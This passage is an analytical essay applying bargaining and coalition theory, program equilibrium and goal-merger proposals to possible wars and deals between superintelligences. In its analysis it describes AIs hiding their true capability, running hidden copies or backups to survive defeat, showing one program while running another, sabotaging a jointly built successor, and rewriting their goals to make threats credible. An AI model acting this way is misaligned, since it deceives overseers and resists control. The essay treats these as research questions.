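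But the income requirement would be easier for an AI to meet, because it could save itself to a disk and wait at almost no cost, whereas people need food every day.

### Coalitions against the strongest

With three or more powers, the strongest can lose even if no single rival could beat it. *Coalition Formation in Non-Democracies* (Acemoglu, Egorov and Sonin, 2008) studies groups whose members can remove each other by force and cannot make binding promises. In a simple version of the model, any coalition with more than half of the group's total power can remove everyone else permanently, without any loss to itself. The same rule then applies among the survivors. Each member's first priority is to survive, and its second is to get as large a share as possible, where shares are proportional to power among the survivors.

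Suppose three actors have powers of 3, 4 and 5. Any two of them could remove the third, but the stronger of the two would then have more than half of the remaining power and would remove its partner. The weaker partner foresees this and refuses to join, so all three survive.

They are safe here because their strengths are unequal. If the weakest grew from 3 to 4, it and the other superintelligence with strength 4 could remove the one with strength 5. The two could then live together safely, since neither would have more than half of their combined strength.

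If a fourth power joins, so that the powers have 3, 4, 5 and 6 units, the three weakest have 12 of the 18 units, enough to remove the strongest, which would have been safer with fewer units. The three also know that they will be safe from each other afterwards, because 3, 4 and 5 is the stable group from before.

Forethought considers a similar problem for trading blocs. If 100 people each control 1% of the economy, 51 of them could form a bloc and outgrow the other 49. But then 26 of the 51 could do the same to the other 25, so people might prefer never to form the first bloc. According to the essay, the risk of a further split probably wouldn't deter a bloc with a shared ideology, a bloc that could bind itself not to split, or a country whose government could stop part of it from breaking away.

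Under the coalition model's rules, a bloc of 51 is unsafe, but a bloc of 64 is safe. Two equals are safe with each other. Among four equals, it would take three to remove the fourth, but two of those three could then remove the third, so nobody can count on keeping a place among the three. The same reasoning makes groups of 8, 16, 32 and 64 safe, so 64 people could exclude the other 36 without fear of being excluded next.

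All these results assume fixed strengths, and unequal growth can quickly overturn them. Suppose that three superintelligences again have strengths of 3, 4 and 5, but the strongest grows by 20% a year and the others by 10%. In the fourth year, the strongest will have more than half of the total strength and can remove both rivals. The middle one would want to attack before then, but it needs help from the weakest. The weakest has no reason to help, because the middle one would remove it after they won.

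In the group of four, moderate growth is dangerous for whoever achieves it. If the 5 grew to 7.5, the 3, 4 and 6 would remove it instead of the 6. A power that wants to dominate has to grow to more than half of the total before the others can act.

Binding promises would change both results too. With 3, 4 and 5, the two weakest could remove the strongest and keep their agreement, which would give each a larger share than any other coalition could. With 3, 4, 5 and 6, the strongest would join the winning side instead of being removed by the others, because the 4 and the 6 would be each other's best partners. Together they have 10 of the 18 units, the smallest possible majority, so each gets its largest possible share.

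A threatened power might also save itself by giving resources to another power. Niou and Ordeshook's *Stability in Anarchic International Systems* models states that fight with, and compete for, a resource they can divide into any amounts. If the 6 had such a resource, it could give four units to the 5, leaving powers of 3, 4, 9 and 2. The 9 would have exactly half of the total, so the others could not remove it. None of them would help it remove another, because it would then have a majority. Superintelligences could make such transfers quickly, by handing over control of computers or money. But the peace would end as soon as the 9 grew slightly faster than the rest.

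### Copying, hiding and attacking by software

The coalition model assumes that the larger side always wins, as if m were infinite. With m = 1, the 3 and 4 together would have only a 58% chance of beating the 5. If they won, the 4 would have only a 57% chance against the 3, and might prefer not to attack. When force is less decisive, the partners can trust each other more, but their attack is riskier. Whether the 5 is safer overall depends on how much the partners would lose if their attack failed.

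The model also assumes that everyone knows everyone's strength. Countries can roughly count each other's tanks, but an AI could hide how capable it is. In the group of four, the 6 would gain by pretending to be a 4.5. The others would then see the 5 as the strongest and remove it, and the 6 could safely reveal itself to the remaining 3 and 4, who together still outweigh it. The 5 would have the same reason to hide, so each might try to look weaker than the other. But a power that looks too weak invites attack. If the 3 in the group of three pretended to be less than 1, the 5 would think it could defeat both rivals at once.

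Copying would make conquest more rewarding. An empire needs years to turn conquered people into loyal soldiers, whereas an AI might be able to run copies of itself on captured computers within hours. Suppose AIs of strength 3, 4 and 5 remove one of strength 6 and take over its computers. If they divide the six units in proportion to their strength, the balance among them remains stable. But if the 5 captures more than four of the six, it has more than half of the total and can remove its allies. To prevent this, the three would have to agree on a division before the attack and somehow make sure that the 5 kept to it.

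Software attacks make total strength a less reliable guide to who would win, because even the weakest power might be the first to find a flaw that its rivals share. In the contest function, finding such a flaw would be a secret change in ψ, and it could outweigh a large difference in resources. If a war instead involved thousands of separate flaws and repairs, luck would average out and the side with more computing power would usually win.

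The coalition model also requires that defeated AIs be removed permanently, which hidden backups would make harder. But a copy without computers to run on has almost no strength, so a defeated AI might survive only as a file while the winners used its data centres.

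## Why would superintelligences fight instead of striking a deal?

The contest and coalition models assume that a power attacks whenever it expects to gain. But like the neighbours in the land dispute, both sides would usually do better to settle and avoid the losses from fighting. In *Rationalist Explanations for War*, the political scientist James Fearon (1995) asks what prevents rational opponents from settling.

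### The bargaining model of war

Suppose two superintelligences, A and B, dispute a resource worth 1. If they fight, A wins all of it with probability 0.7, and each side loses 0.1 to the war whoever wins. Fighting is therefore worth 0.7 − 0.1 = 0.6 to A and 0.3 − 0.1 = 0.2 to B. A gains from any settlement that gives it more than 0.6, and B gains from any that leaves it more than 0.2, so both prefer any split that gives A between 0.6 and 0.8. The width of this bargaining range equals their combined losses from the war, so a more destructive war widens it.

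Fearon measures the costs of war relative to what is at stake. If superintelligences were competing for the solar system's resources over millions of years, even a war that wrecked most of Earth's industry might be a small loss relative to the prize. With costs of 0.001 each, the range of splits that both sides prefer to war would shrink to between 0.699 and 0.701, and a tiny misjudgement could put an offer outside it. Goals with diminishing returns widen the range. If each AI valued a share at its square root, so that a quarter of the resource was worth half as much as all of it, and the costs were 0.1 each, both would prefer any split that gave A between 0.36 and 0.96 to war.

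Sufficiently rational AIs might still fight if they can't trust each other to keep a deal, though some people conclude that they would work out who was likely to win and divide things accordingly. Some things, such as sole control of a network, can't be divided, but Robert Powell points out in *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006) that the two sides could draw lots. If A would win a war with probability 0.7, a lottery with the same odds is worth 0.7 of the prize to A and 0.3 to B, which is better for both than war because it avoids the destruction. The same lottery would suit AIs that like gambling too much to accept any fixed split. But after the draw, the loser still has its weapons and has no reason to honour the result.

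Clifton, Martin and DiGiovanni (2022) examine whether the optimistic conclusion holds for advanced AIs in a series of essays, *When does technical work to reduce AGI conflict make a difference?* Clifton's essay in the series, *When would AGIs engage in conflict?*, traces nearly all costly conflict between rational agents to private information, inability to commit or failure to coordinate. It adds a fourth possible cause, that an agent's preferences make conflict attractive. None of these causes makes war certain. Gartzke's *War Is in the Error Term* argues that Fearon's conditions are necessary for war but not sufficient, and that explaining why a particular dispute ended in war is like explaining why a coin came up heads.

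### Private information

Suppose A doesn't know how much damage a war would do to B, and thinks 0.05 and 0.25 are equally likely. If A demands 0.75 of the resource, B will give in either way. If A demands 0.95, B will give in only if the damage would be 0.25. Otherwise B will fight, and a war is worth 0.6 to A. The larger demand is therefore worth (0.95 + 0.6)/2 = 0.775 to A on average, which is more than 0.75, so a rational A makes it and accepts a 50% chance of war.

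B can't prevent this by announcing that a war would do it little damage, because it would say the same if the damage would be great. Fearon proves that in a model of this kind, mere announcements don't change the demand or the risk of war. An action that a bluffer wouldn't dare to take, such as mobilising an army, is more convincing, but it may be convincing because it makes war more likely.

Strength can be even harder to reveal than costs. Before Russia and Japan went to war in 1904, Russian leaders were almost certain that they could defeat Japan, while the Japanese chief of staff put the odds at fifty-fifty if Japan attacked at once. Japan had much better intelligence about Russian forces in the region. The Russians would have had no reason to believe Japan if it had merely announced this, and explaining its plan would have helped them defeat it. A superintelligence that had found a secret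 flaw in its rival's software would face the same problem, because it could prove its strength by describing the flaw, but the rival would then repair it.

If both sides are optimistic, the bargaining range can disappear. Suppose A and B each think they have a 0.7 chance of winning. If war costs each side 0.1, each demands at least 0.6, and no split satisfies both. Fearon argues that rational opponents would treat each other's confidence as evidence and revise their own estimates. But he knew of no clear case in which a government had lowered its estimate of its chances in a war because its opponent refused to back down. Superintelligences should be better at making such revisions, so simple overconfidence would probably cause fewer wars among them than it has among people.

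However, superintelligences would have less evidence for judging who would win. Goldstein notes that a first war between AIs and people would have no precedent, and that nobody knows how to convert a test score into a chance of victory. Both points apply equally to a first war between AIs. Rendall and colleagues add that a state could enter a confrontation without knowing that a cyberattack had already compromised its systems.

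A superintelligence with several rivals has a further reason to fight. If B accepts a small share from A, other powers may conclude that B is weak and make demands of their own. Fearon uses this reasoning to explain why small nations sometimes fight losing wars against large ones, since a reputation for being hard to subdue may be worth the damage.

### When one side is about to become stronger

Powell doubts that ignorance is the main cause of war, and if he is right, better information would not bring peace. His reason is that many wars go on long after the fighters have learned each other's strength. Of the 123 civil wars that began between 1945 and 1999, 70 lasted at least five years. Britain also became more willing to fight Germany in 1939 as it learned more about Hitler's aims.

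Powell and Fearon show that two sides that agree about everything can still fight if one will soon be much stronger. Suppose that one unit of resources arrives each year and the discount factor is 0.9, so the whole stream is worth 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10 today. This year, A and B would each have a 0.5 chance of winning a war. From next year on, B's chance will be 0.2. If they fight, each side loses one unit, and the winner gets the whole stream.

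If B fights now, it can expect 0.5 × 10 − 1 = 4. If it waits, a war next year will be worth only 0.2 × 10 − 1 = 1. In Fearon's version, the rising side makes all the later demands, so next year A will offer B only 1, just enough to prevent a war. Even if A gives B everything that arrives this year, peace is worth only 1 + 0.9 × 1 = 1.9 to B.

Powell's version allows A to be more generous. Next year, A could get 0.8 × 10 − 1 = 7 by fighting, so B can't believe a promise to take less. That leaves at most 3 for B, and the best credible peace is worth 1 + 0.9 × 3 = 3.7 to B. This is still less than the 4 B expects from war, so B attacks. An equal split forever would give each side 5, which is better than the 4 each expects from war, and it fails only because A would have good reason to break it next year.

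In this model, as Fearon emphasises, B attacks because it fears the peace it would have to accept, not because it fears being attacked later. B would attack even if A were completely honest about its intentions.

The speed of the shift matters as much as its size. If B's chance fell from 0.5 to 0.2 in ten yearly steps of 0.03, A could prevent an attack by giving B 67% of the first year's resources and a smaller share each year after that. If the fall were sudden, B would lose more than A could make up for with a single year's resources. Negotiating more often wouldn't help, because each round would have less to divide.

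Fast AI progress could easily produce shifts of this size. Under a contest function with a decisiveness of 1, B's chance of winning falls from 0.5 to 0.2 if A goes from equally strong to four times as strong, which takes two doublings. Faster progress also makes the same gap in time matter more. If strength went from doubling every four months to doubling every month, the chance of winning for a follower four months behind would fall from 0.33 to 0.06. Goldstein also expects AIs to gain some abilities suddenly as training grows, which would leave little time to arrange payments.

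States have acted on fears like these. Goldstein gives the example of Israel, which bombed an Iraqi reactor in 1981 to stop Iraq from developing nuclear weapons. But Rendall and colleagues see reasons to doubt that states would start a preventive war over AI. Leaders may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, an attack may not stop the rival's programme, and the leading countries have nuclear weapons. A superintelligence is unlikely to dismiss the idea of superintelligence, but the other two reasons might still restrain it, since a preventive attack makes sense only if it has a fair chance of success.

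### First strikes, valuable assets and the cost of guarding

An advantage for whoever attacks first can have the same effect as a power shift. Suppose that A would win with probability 0.85 if it struck first and 0.55 if B did. If fighting also loses each side the equivalent of 0.1 of the prize, A will hold back only if it gets at least 0.75, and B only if A gets at most 0.65, so no division will stop both from attacking. Leventoğlu and Slantchev (2007) summarise Powell's explanation that a side that waits lets the advantage pass to its opponent. The prospect of future dealings doesn't help either, because a side that has been destroyed can't retaliate later.

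Attacks that exploit secret software flaws could create a large first-strike advantage, because they work only until the target repairs the flaw. Fearon doubts that such advantages often cause wars by themselves, since the European powers of 1914 had lived in peace for years with the same weapons. He thinks it more plausible that first-strike advantages narrow the range of deals both sides would prefer to war, which makes the other causes of war more dangerous.

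Sometimes the disputed object is itself a source of power. In 1939, Finland refused to give the Soviet Union a few small islands, partly because it expected Stalin to use them to demand more. Between AIs, the object might be a chip factory or permission to self-improve, which Goldstein suggests as an example for disputes between AIs and people. Powell finds that a series of concessions need not lead to war if each one shifts the balance of power only slightly. For war to result, a single concession must shift the chance of victory by a large amount, at least 25 percentage points if war would destroy a fifth of everything. A permit for one huge training run could cause a shift that large. Dividing the run into smaller stages might make agreement possible.

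Powell also describes how the burden of deterrence can lead to war even when the balance of power doesn't shift. Suppose A and B are permanently equal and each gets half of the stream of resources, worth 5. If each must use 0.2 a year to deter the other, peace is worth 5 − 2 = 3, while war is still worth 4 because the winner can stop guarding. Both would be better off disarming, but neither can trust the other to do it. Eisenhower worried about this in 1953, when he wrote that the cost of deterring the Soviet Union forever might drive the United States to war or to some form of dictatorship.

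Patience makes this problem worse, although it usually helps cooperation. With a discount factor of 0.99, the stream is worth 100, guarded peace is worth 30, and war is worth 49. An AI that planned for the very distant future might therefore accept one terrible war to avoid maintaining guards forever.

### Demands that don't fit together

In the first example, A and B would both rather accept any split that gives A between 0.6 and 0.8 than fight. Suppose that before they meet, A redesigns itself so that it can't accept less than 0.75, and B does the same with 0.35. Either demand would succeed against a flexible opponent. But the demands add up to 1.1, which is more than the whole, so A and B fight and get 0.6 and 0.2.

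Both may have chosen sensibly. A could have safely demanded 0.65. The firm demand gets A 0.75 if B is flexible and 0.6 if B has bound itself, so it is the better choice if A thinks the chance that B is bound is below two thirds. The same is true for B. If each puts the chance at one half, both bind themselves and war is certain. Fearon thinks that two states could easily solve a pure coordination problem by talking, but talking can't help AIs that have already bound themselves. More reliable commitments don't help either. Clifton suggests that each AI could add a fallback rule in advance, under which incompatible demands lead to another round of bargaining.

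Enemies also have to coordinate if they want to keep a war limited. In Goldstein's example, each side gets 0.4 if both hold back and 0.1 if neither does. If only one holds back, it gets nothing and the other gets 0.3. Holding back is therefore better only if the enemy is more than 50% likely to do the same. Human enemies have often relied on limits that both can recognise, such as stopping at a coastline or not using nuclear weapons. Goldstein fears that AIs and people would lack such shared limits, because AIs may have no cities or civilians. Two AIs would be more alike and might agree to limits such as sparing each other's backups.

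### Preferences that favour conflict

These examples all assume that each side cares only about its own share. A spiteful AI also values its rival's losses. Suppose that A and B each value a loss to their rival half as much as an equal gain for themselves. In the first example, the bargaining range then shrinks from 0.6–0.8 to about 0.67–0.73. If they value both equally, the range disappears, because each side counts the damage that war does to its rival as an equal gain for itself.

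Clifton considers pure spite unlikely but thinks training could produce milder forms. If developers keep whichever AI scores best relative to its opponents, an AI that gives up one point to make its opponent lose three will do well. An AI might also learn vindictiveness from examples of human behavior that people would not endorse on reflection. Developers could reduce this risk by grading AIs on how well they do a task instead of on whether they beat each other.

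An AI might even adopt such preferences deliberately. *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis* (Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström, 2020) argues that an AI could have reason to rewrite its own goals in order to bargain, promise or threaten more effectively. For example, an AI that really wanted revenge would not have to bluff when it threatened to retaliate. But rewriting its goals makes an AI more persuasive only if others can see at least part of them; otherwise it just makes the AI more dangerous.

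A power may also contain factions with different interests. In another of Powell's models, leaders who expect a victory to help them stay in office may prefer war to a deal that would benefit their country as a whole. That could matter if a government controlled a superintelligence, or if the copies of one AI developed different goals and competed for control.

### Why the danger may be greatest early on

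Clifton argues that AIs may be able to start destructive wars before they can inspect each other or build successors that keep promises. In that case, early AIs might be little better than people at avoiding war. This order seems plausible because current models can already nearly complete an attack on a simulated company network, while people, as Goldstein notes, have little insight into how AI systems will pursue their goals.

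Even an AI that knew how to make itself trustworthy might not have time to do it. Suppose that redesigning itself so that rivals could check its promises took two months, and that it stopped improving in the meantime. If an equally strong rival doubled in strength every month, the first AI would finish with a quarter of the rival's strength and, with a decisiveness of 1, a 0.2 chance of winning a war. The redesign, though meant to prevent war, would cause the kind of power shift in Powell's example. Both AIs might prefer to stop improving and redesign themselves at the same time, but each would need to know that the other had really stopped.

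If progress later slows and methods of inspection improve, both problems should become easier, though they might not disappear. Clifton suggests that how willing a vast AI civilisation is to fight could depend on so many details that others could find out only by running simulations that require a lot of computation. But by then, the powers might have had a long time to learn to coexist.

### Could prediction, disclosure or payment prevent war?

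Superintelligences would presumably predict the outcome of a war better than any general. If A could work out exactly what B would lose by fighting, it would never demand too much, and a war caused by private information would not happen. But better prediction doesn't help when power is about to shift, because A and B already agree about the future. It could even bring the war forward, because B would see the danger sooner.

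Disclosure could work if the AIs can prove what they reveal. The strongest kind of AI would want to show its strength to get a better deal. The next strongest would then have to do the same, or others would take it for something weaker, and so on until others assumed that any silent AI was weak. The argument fails when disclosure itself destroys an advantage, as with the secret flaw. Clifton proposes that the AIs let copies of themselves inspect each other and report back only what the bargain requires. That would address hidden strength, but a declining power would still need a reason to trust a rising one's future behaviour.

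The most direct answer to a power shift is for the side gaining power to compensate the other in advance, so that the other doesn't have to trust it to be generous later. Fearon notes that European states which gained territory were once expected to let their rivals gain some too, which reduced the rivals' reason to attack. In the numerical example, A is about to become four times as strong as B. If A first handed over 30% of its fighting resources, B's chance of victory would fall only to 0.44 instead of 0.2. If A also gave B everything that arrived in the first year, peace would be worth about 4.1 to B and 5.9 to A, while each could expect only 4 from fighting.

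AIs might find such transfers easier than states do. If A's growing strength came from better software, it could give B a copy with very little effort and prevent most of the shift in power. But B would have to check the software for hidden means of control, which might take longer than the shift itself. A would also have to worry about what B might do with its new strength, especially if B had allies.

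## Could superintelligences make agreements that bind?

In Powell's examples, A and B both prefer a peaceful division to war, and fight only because neither can trust the other's promises. No court can enforce a contract between them, so each needs another reason to believe that its rival will keep its word. The most familiar reason is that they will have to deal with each other again.

### Repeated play

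In a prisoner's dilemma, two players each choose whether to cooperate or defect. Each gets 2 points if both cooperate and 1 point if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 points and the other gets 0. Defecting earns a player 1 more point whatever the other does, so two players who meet only once both defect, although both would be better off if both cooperated. For superintelligences, cooperating might mean staying out of each other's computers.

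Now suppose they play every year, and each cooperates until the other defects, then defects forever. With a discount factor of δ, permanent cooperation is worth 2/(1 − δ). A player that defects gets 3 this year and 1 in every later year, which is worth 3 + δ/(1 − δ). Cooperation is at least as good if 2 ≥ 3(1 − δ) + δ, which means δ ≥ ½.

The threshold rises if cheating is hard to detect. If a defector could collect 3 a year for three years before its victim noticed, cooperation would require δ³ ≥ ½, or a discount factor of at least 0.79.

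Repeated play sustains cooperation much less well if one defection can be final. Suppose a defection has probability q of permanently disabling the victim, after which the defector gets 3 every year. Cooperation then requires a discount factor δ of at least 1/(2(1 − q)), which is 0.67 when q = 0.25 and 0.83 when q = 0.4. Once q reaches ½, no discount factor below 1 is high enough. More patience can't help then, because a player that cares more about future punishment also cares more about the gains from a permanent victory.

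Forethought's *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* (2026) suggests that two great powers could avoid this problem by growing in proportion, so that neither ever gets close to a decisive advantage and each can punish small violations. Each would have to be able to observe the other's strength. The Soviet Union and the United States did something similar with nuclear weapons, which they counted using satellites and inspections. They also limited their missile defences, because a side that could not protect itself had less reason to attack. Superintelligences might likewise agree that each will leave the others a way to disable it. But the arrangement would fail if one of them could secretly develop a decisive weapon, and software is much easier to hide than missiles.

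### Machines that enforce a promise

Forethought's main example shows how much two sides could gain from a promise that held even after one pulled ahead. The United States and China each have 10 units of resources and an even chance of gaining a decisive advantage, which would leave the winner with 10,000 units and the loser with 1. If both value every tenfold increase equally, the gamble is worth the same to each as a guaranteed 100 units, while an equal split would give each 5,000. But a country that thought its chance of winning was above about 92% would rather gamble. The two therefore have to agree while they are still uncertain who will win, and the agreement has to bind whichever of them later finds it could win.

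One solution is for each side to put an AI in charge of retaliation and program it to respond to any violation, even when responding no longer benefits its owner. Forethought compares this to Dead Hand, a system for launching nuclear weapons automatically, but an AI could match its response to the size of the violation. A side could also install an AI that damages that side's own facilities if the side breaks the deal. Either way, the rival has to check that the AI will do this, which may be as difficult as checking for hidden weapons.

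The two sides could instead build an enforcer together, such as an army controlled by an AI that follows only the treaty. People have never built a joint enforcer on a world scale, partly because an army strong enough to restrain great powers would be worth almost any effort to capture. An AI's motives might be harder to corrupt than a general's, and the AI could also handle cases that the treaty's drafters did not foresee. Forethought's *AGI and Lock-in* suggests preserving AI minds that would give mostly unambiguous judgments about new situations, so that an agreement's meaning would not drift over the centuries.

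### Programs that read each other's code

A promise is easier to believe if the other side can read the instructions that will carry it out. In *Program Equilibrium*, Tennenholtz (2004) considers players who each submit a program to play a single round of the prisoner's dilemma for them. Each program can read the other's text before choosing. Suppose both players submit a program that cooperates if the other program is identical to it and defects otherwise. Both programs then cooperate, and each player gets 2. If one player submits anything else, the other's program defects, and the player who switched gets at most 1. Neither player gains by switching, so cooperation is an equilibrium even though the game is played only once.

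Tennenholtz proves that programs of this kind can support any outcome the players could reach by choosing their moves independently, as long as each player gets at least as much as it would if the others did their best to hurt it. Reading each other's code can therefore make an unfair deal as binding as a fair one. In the example, where each player's minimum is 1, the players could agree that B always cooperates while A defects 40% of the time, which gives A 2.4 and B 1.2 on average. B would still submit the agreed program, because any other would get it at most 1.

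The test for identical text is fragile. In Critch's *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016), adding a comment to one program is enough to make the other defect against it. Superintelligences from different developers would have different code, so they could not use this method unless they first agreed on a common program.

Barasz, Christiano and colleagues (2014), in *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, replace the test with a search for a mathematical proof. Their program, FairBot, cooperates if it can prove that its opponent will cooperate with it, and otherwise defects. When two FairBots meet, each seems to be waiting for the other, but they do cooperate:

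1. If there is a proof that both cooperate, each FairBot can find a proof that the other cooperates, and will then cooperate itself.
2. Each FairBot can work this out by reading the two programs. So it can prove the statement "if there is a proof that both cooperate, then both cooperate".
3. Löb's theorem, a result in mathematical logic, applies to any statement for which a system can prove "if there is a proof of this, then it is true". It guarantees that the system can also prove the statement itself.
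4. There is therefore a proof that both cooperate. Each FairBot finds it and cooperates.

FairBot cooperates only if it finds a proof that its opponent cooperates, so no program can exploit it by defecting while it cooperates. This assumes, as *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) points out, that the proof system never proves anything false. Two FairBots can cooperate even if they use different programming languages or, within limits, different proof systems. A real program can't search forever, but a version that checks every proof up to a fixed length also works if the limit is high enough.

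FairBot also cooperates with a program that cooperates with everyone, so it scores 2 when it could have scored 3 by defecting. Barasz and colleagues therefore designed PrudentBot, which also requires a proof that its opponent would defect against a program that always defects. PrudentBot cooperates with FairBot and with itself, but defects against programs that cooperate unconditionally.

A program could also simulate its opponent by running its code. But if both programs do this, A simulates B simulating A, and so on without end. The computer scientist Caspar Oesterheld solved this by having each program cooperate without running a simulation in a small fraction of cases, such as 5%, and otherwise copy what its opponent does against it. The chain then ends after 20 programs on average. A player who always defects against such a program gets 1.1, which is much worse than 2. Cooper, Oesterheld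 and Conitzer, in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria*, call programs of this type relatively robust because they respond in the same way to any two opponents that act alike. That makes them a better model for AIs with different designs, although simulating a superintelligence 20 times over could take a lot of computation.

### Revealing a secret in exchange for a promise

Code reading could also prevent some of the wars that private information causes. *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure* (Di Giovanni and Clifton, 2023) describes a country that could prove its army's strength by admitting inspectors, but the inspectors would also discover its weak point.

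For example, suppose that A and B dispute a resource worth 1 and that each would lose 0.1 by fighting, whoever wins. B would win a war half the time if strong and 20% of the time if weak, so war is worth 0.4 to a strong B and 0.1 to a weak one. A thinks there is an 80% chance that B is weak. If A offers 0.4, B accepts in either case and A keeps 0.6. If A offers only 0.1, a weak B accepts and a strong B fights. The low offer gives A an average of 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.8, so A makes it.

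A strong B could avoid the war by letting A inspect it, and A would then offer 0.4. But if A could use what it learned to launch a surprise attack that left B 0.3 worse off, B would end up with only 0.1, so it would do better to keep its secret and fight.

With conditional disclosure, B's program first reads A's program. It reveals B's secrets only if A's program will offer a strong B at least 0.45 and leave the weak point alone. A keeps 0.55 instead of the 0.4 it would get from fighting a strong opponent, and B does better than in a war. Di Giovanni and Clifton prove that with such programs, any efficient outcome can be an equilibrium if each side gets at least what it could get while the others were punishing it. An outcome is efficient if nobody could gain without somebody else losing. The example shows that the ability to disclose without conditions does not guarantee this result.

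But B also has to show A its program, and the secret may be in the code. One option is to build an AI so that the part that makes decisions is separate from the part that stores secrets. The other is Clifton's idea of letting copies of the AIs inspect each other, in this case inside a secure box. The box deletes its contents if any copy tries to send out something that another AI refused to disclose. This doesn't require the box to exercise judgment, but both sides have to trust whoever built it.

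### Building a common successor

Under all these agreements, the two powers have to keep checking each other. Dai (2008), in *trade or merge?*, compares them to two companies. The companies can trade, and keep bargaining and enforcing contracts for as long as the relationship lasts, or they can merge, which makes it harder to keep managers working for the owners. AIs might be able to merge without that problem. They would build a third AI that maximises a weighted average of their goals, and give it all their information and property. In such a goal merger, they would have to check the new AI only while building it. Dai thinks this would be much easier than finding out what code an existing AI is running.

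The successor maximises wU_A + (1 − w)U_B, where U_A and U_B measure how well an outcome satisfies A and B, and w is a weight between 0 and 1 that A and B have to agree on. Suppose that each values a share of the resources at the square root of that share. If w = ½, the successor divides the resources equally, and if w = ⅔, it uses 80% of them for A's goals.

Weights alone are not enough if the goals are hard to combine. Suppose the successor can do exactly what A wants or exactly what B wants, either of which is worth 1 to the one who wants it and 0 to the other, or it can choose a compromise worth 0.4 to each. No choice of w makes it pick the compromise. With equal weights, either extreme scores 0.5 and the compromise only 0.4. Both would also do better with a coin toss between the extremes, which is worth 0.5 to each on average.

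But equal weights don't guarantee a coin toss. They make the successor indifferent between tossing a coin and doing what A wants, and if w were 0.51, it would always do what A wants. A and B therefore have to specify the odds of the lottery as well as the weights. If each could expect 0.3 from a war, both would accept any lottery that gave A a chance between 30% and 70%. In Powell's lottery, the loser still had its weapons after the draw and could fight the result. A successor removes this weakness if A and B hand over their weapons before it draws.

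### When the parties expect different things

*Toward negotiable reinforcement learning* (Critch, 2017) proves that if a shared AI can choose at random between whole policies at the start, every efficient policy for it maximises some weighted sum of what the parties expect to get. The paper also shows that if the parties have different beliefs, the weights must change as events unfold.

In his example, Alice and Bob own a robot that is about to divide a cake. Each values half of the cake at 20 and all of it at 30. Alice is 90% sure the robot's camera will show the cake as red, and Bob is 90% sure it will show it as green. If the robot always halves the cake, each gets 20. But if it gives the whole cake to Alice when it sees red and to Bob when it sees green, each expects 0.9 × 30 = 27. Both prefer the second policy because it amounts to a bet that each is confident of winning.

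A robot that gave Alice and Bob fixed weights would not make this choice. To get the efficient result, the robot has to multiply each person's original weight by the probability that person gave to what the robot has seen. If the weights start equal, seeing red changes them to 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45 for Alice and 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05 for Bob, a ratio of 9 to 1. The robot then gives Alice the whole cake. If a second, independent observation favoured Alice's prediction as strongly, the ratio would be 81 to 1.

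So an efficient successor gives more and more weight to the goals of whichever party predicted events better. The problem with Dai's proposal is that it would average the parties' beliefs as well as their goals. A robot built this way would think red and green equally likely and halve the cake, so Alice and Bob would each get 20 instead of the 27 they could have expected.

The result could be harsh on an AI that was confident and wrong. If B had given a one-in-a-million probability to an event that A thought quite likely, and the event happened, B's goals would count for almost nothing from then on. But Critch assumes that the parties know each other's beliefs and still disagree. Superintelligences that had shared their evidence would probably disagree about much less, and if they agreed completely, the weights would never change. An AI might, however, misstate its beliefs to get better terms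 or exaggerate what it would get without a deal, a problem Critch leaves unsolved.

### Would AIs that can merge defeat those that can't?

In a later post, *Strategic implications of AIs' ability to coordinate at low cost*, Dai argues that the ability to merge would be an important part of an AI's competitiveness. In the coalition model, powers with strengths of 3, 4 and 5 are all safe because the 3 can't trust the 4. If the 3 and the 4 could merge, they would form a single AI with a strength of 7 out of 12 and no partner to fear. The 5 would therefore try to merge with one of them first. The balance is stable when AIs can't make binding promises, but the ability to merge would turn it into a race to find a partner.

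Dai worries that this would put corrigible AIs, which let people shut them down or change how they work, at a disadvantage. A corrigible AI apparently could not merge with one that was not corrigible or that answered to different people, so developers who kept their AIs under control might lose to developers who did not. I think this disadvantage is real but not always decisive. Two corrigible AIs could still merge if the people in charge of them agreed on joint control, and a corrigible AI could use treaties and enforcers instead of merging.

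The argument also depends on how early merging becomes possible. Today's AIs can't merge in this way. If the ability to coordinate improves gradually, AIs will probably make limited agreements long before they can hand everything to a successor, and some may be conquered before they can merge.

### How would they know what they were agreeing to?

Tennenholtz's programs run on a shared computer, so there is no doubt about which code is running. Two superintelligences, A and B, in separate data centres would not have that assurance. A could show B a cooperative program and run a different one. It could also run the cooperative program but keep a second, hostile AI somewhere else. Proofs about code would not prevent either deception. A and B could do that only by inspecting each other's hardware, monitoring electricity use and searching for hidden computers.

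A jointly built successor avoids part of the problem because both sides can watch it being built. But *freeing thucydides*, a forum post about AIs that negotiate peace between rival states, acknowledges that one side could subtly sabotage the successor's training. Inspecting an AI's weights, the numbers that store what it has learned, does not by itself reveal how it will behave, and the parties also need to check every tool they use to check the successor.

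The post argues that a deal needs only enough verification to make it better than the alternative. Suppose that an honest merger is worth 0.5 to B, a sabotaged one is worth nothing and war is worth 0.4. B should agree if it is more than 80% sure that the merger is honest. If war were destructive enough to be worth only 0.1 to B, that threshold would fall to 20%. The lower threshold makes agreement more likely, but the AIs with most to fear from war would accept the riskiest mergers, and A might cheat because it knew that B would accept the risk.

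A reader's comment on the post suggests that, as the stakes rise, each side may instead find the danger of losing everything intolerable and attack before anybody can work out a deal. The outcome would then depend on whether AI improves coordination faster than it increases the danger that one side takes everything.

A learned network also may not contain anything like U_A. The rule in Tennenholtz's example program is a single line that a reader can easily find, but a neural network's goals and commitments may be spread over billions of numbers. Di Giovanni and Clifton doubt that AIs trained separately by different developers could understand each other's commitments unless the developers had planned for it. They think neural networks could learn parts of their program, but how to do this in practice remains an open question.

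Superintelligences might get around this by redesigning themselves to have clear goals before they merge. Or the successor could keep copies of A and B and ask them how much they like each outcome, instead of extracting a formula from them. These copies would resemble the preserved minds in *AGI and Lock-in*. But each copy would have a reason to exaggerate its preferences, and the successor would still need a way to compare A's answers with B's.

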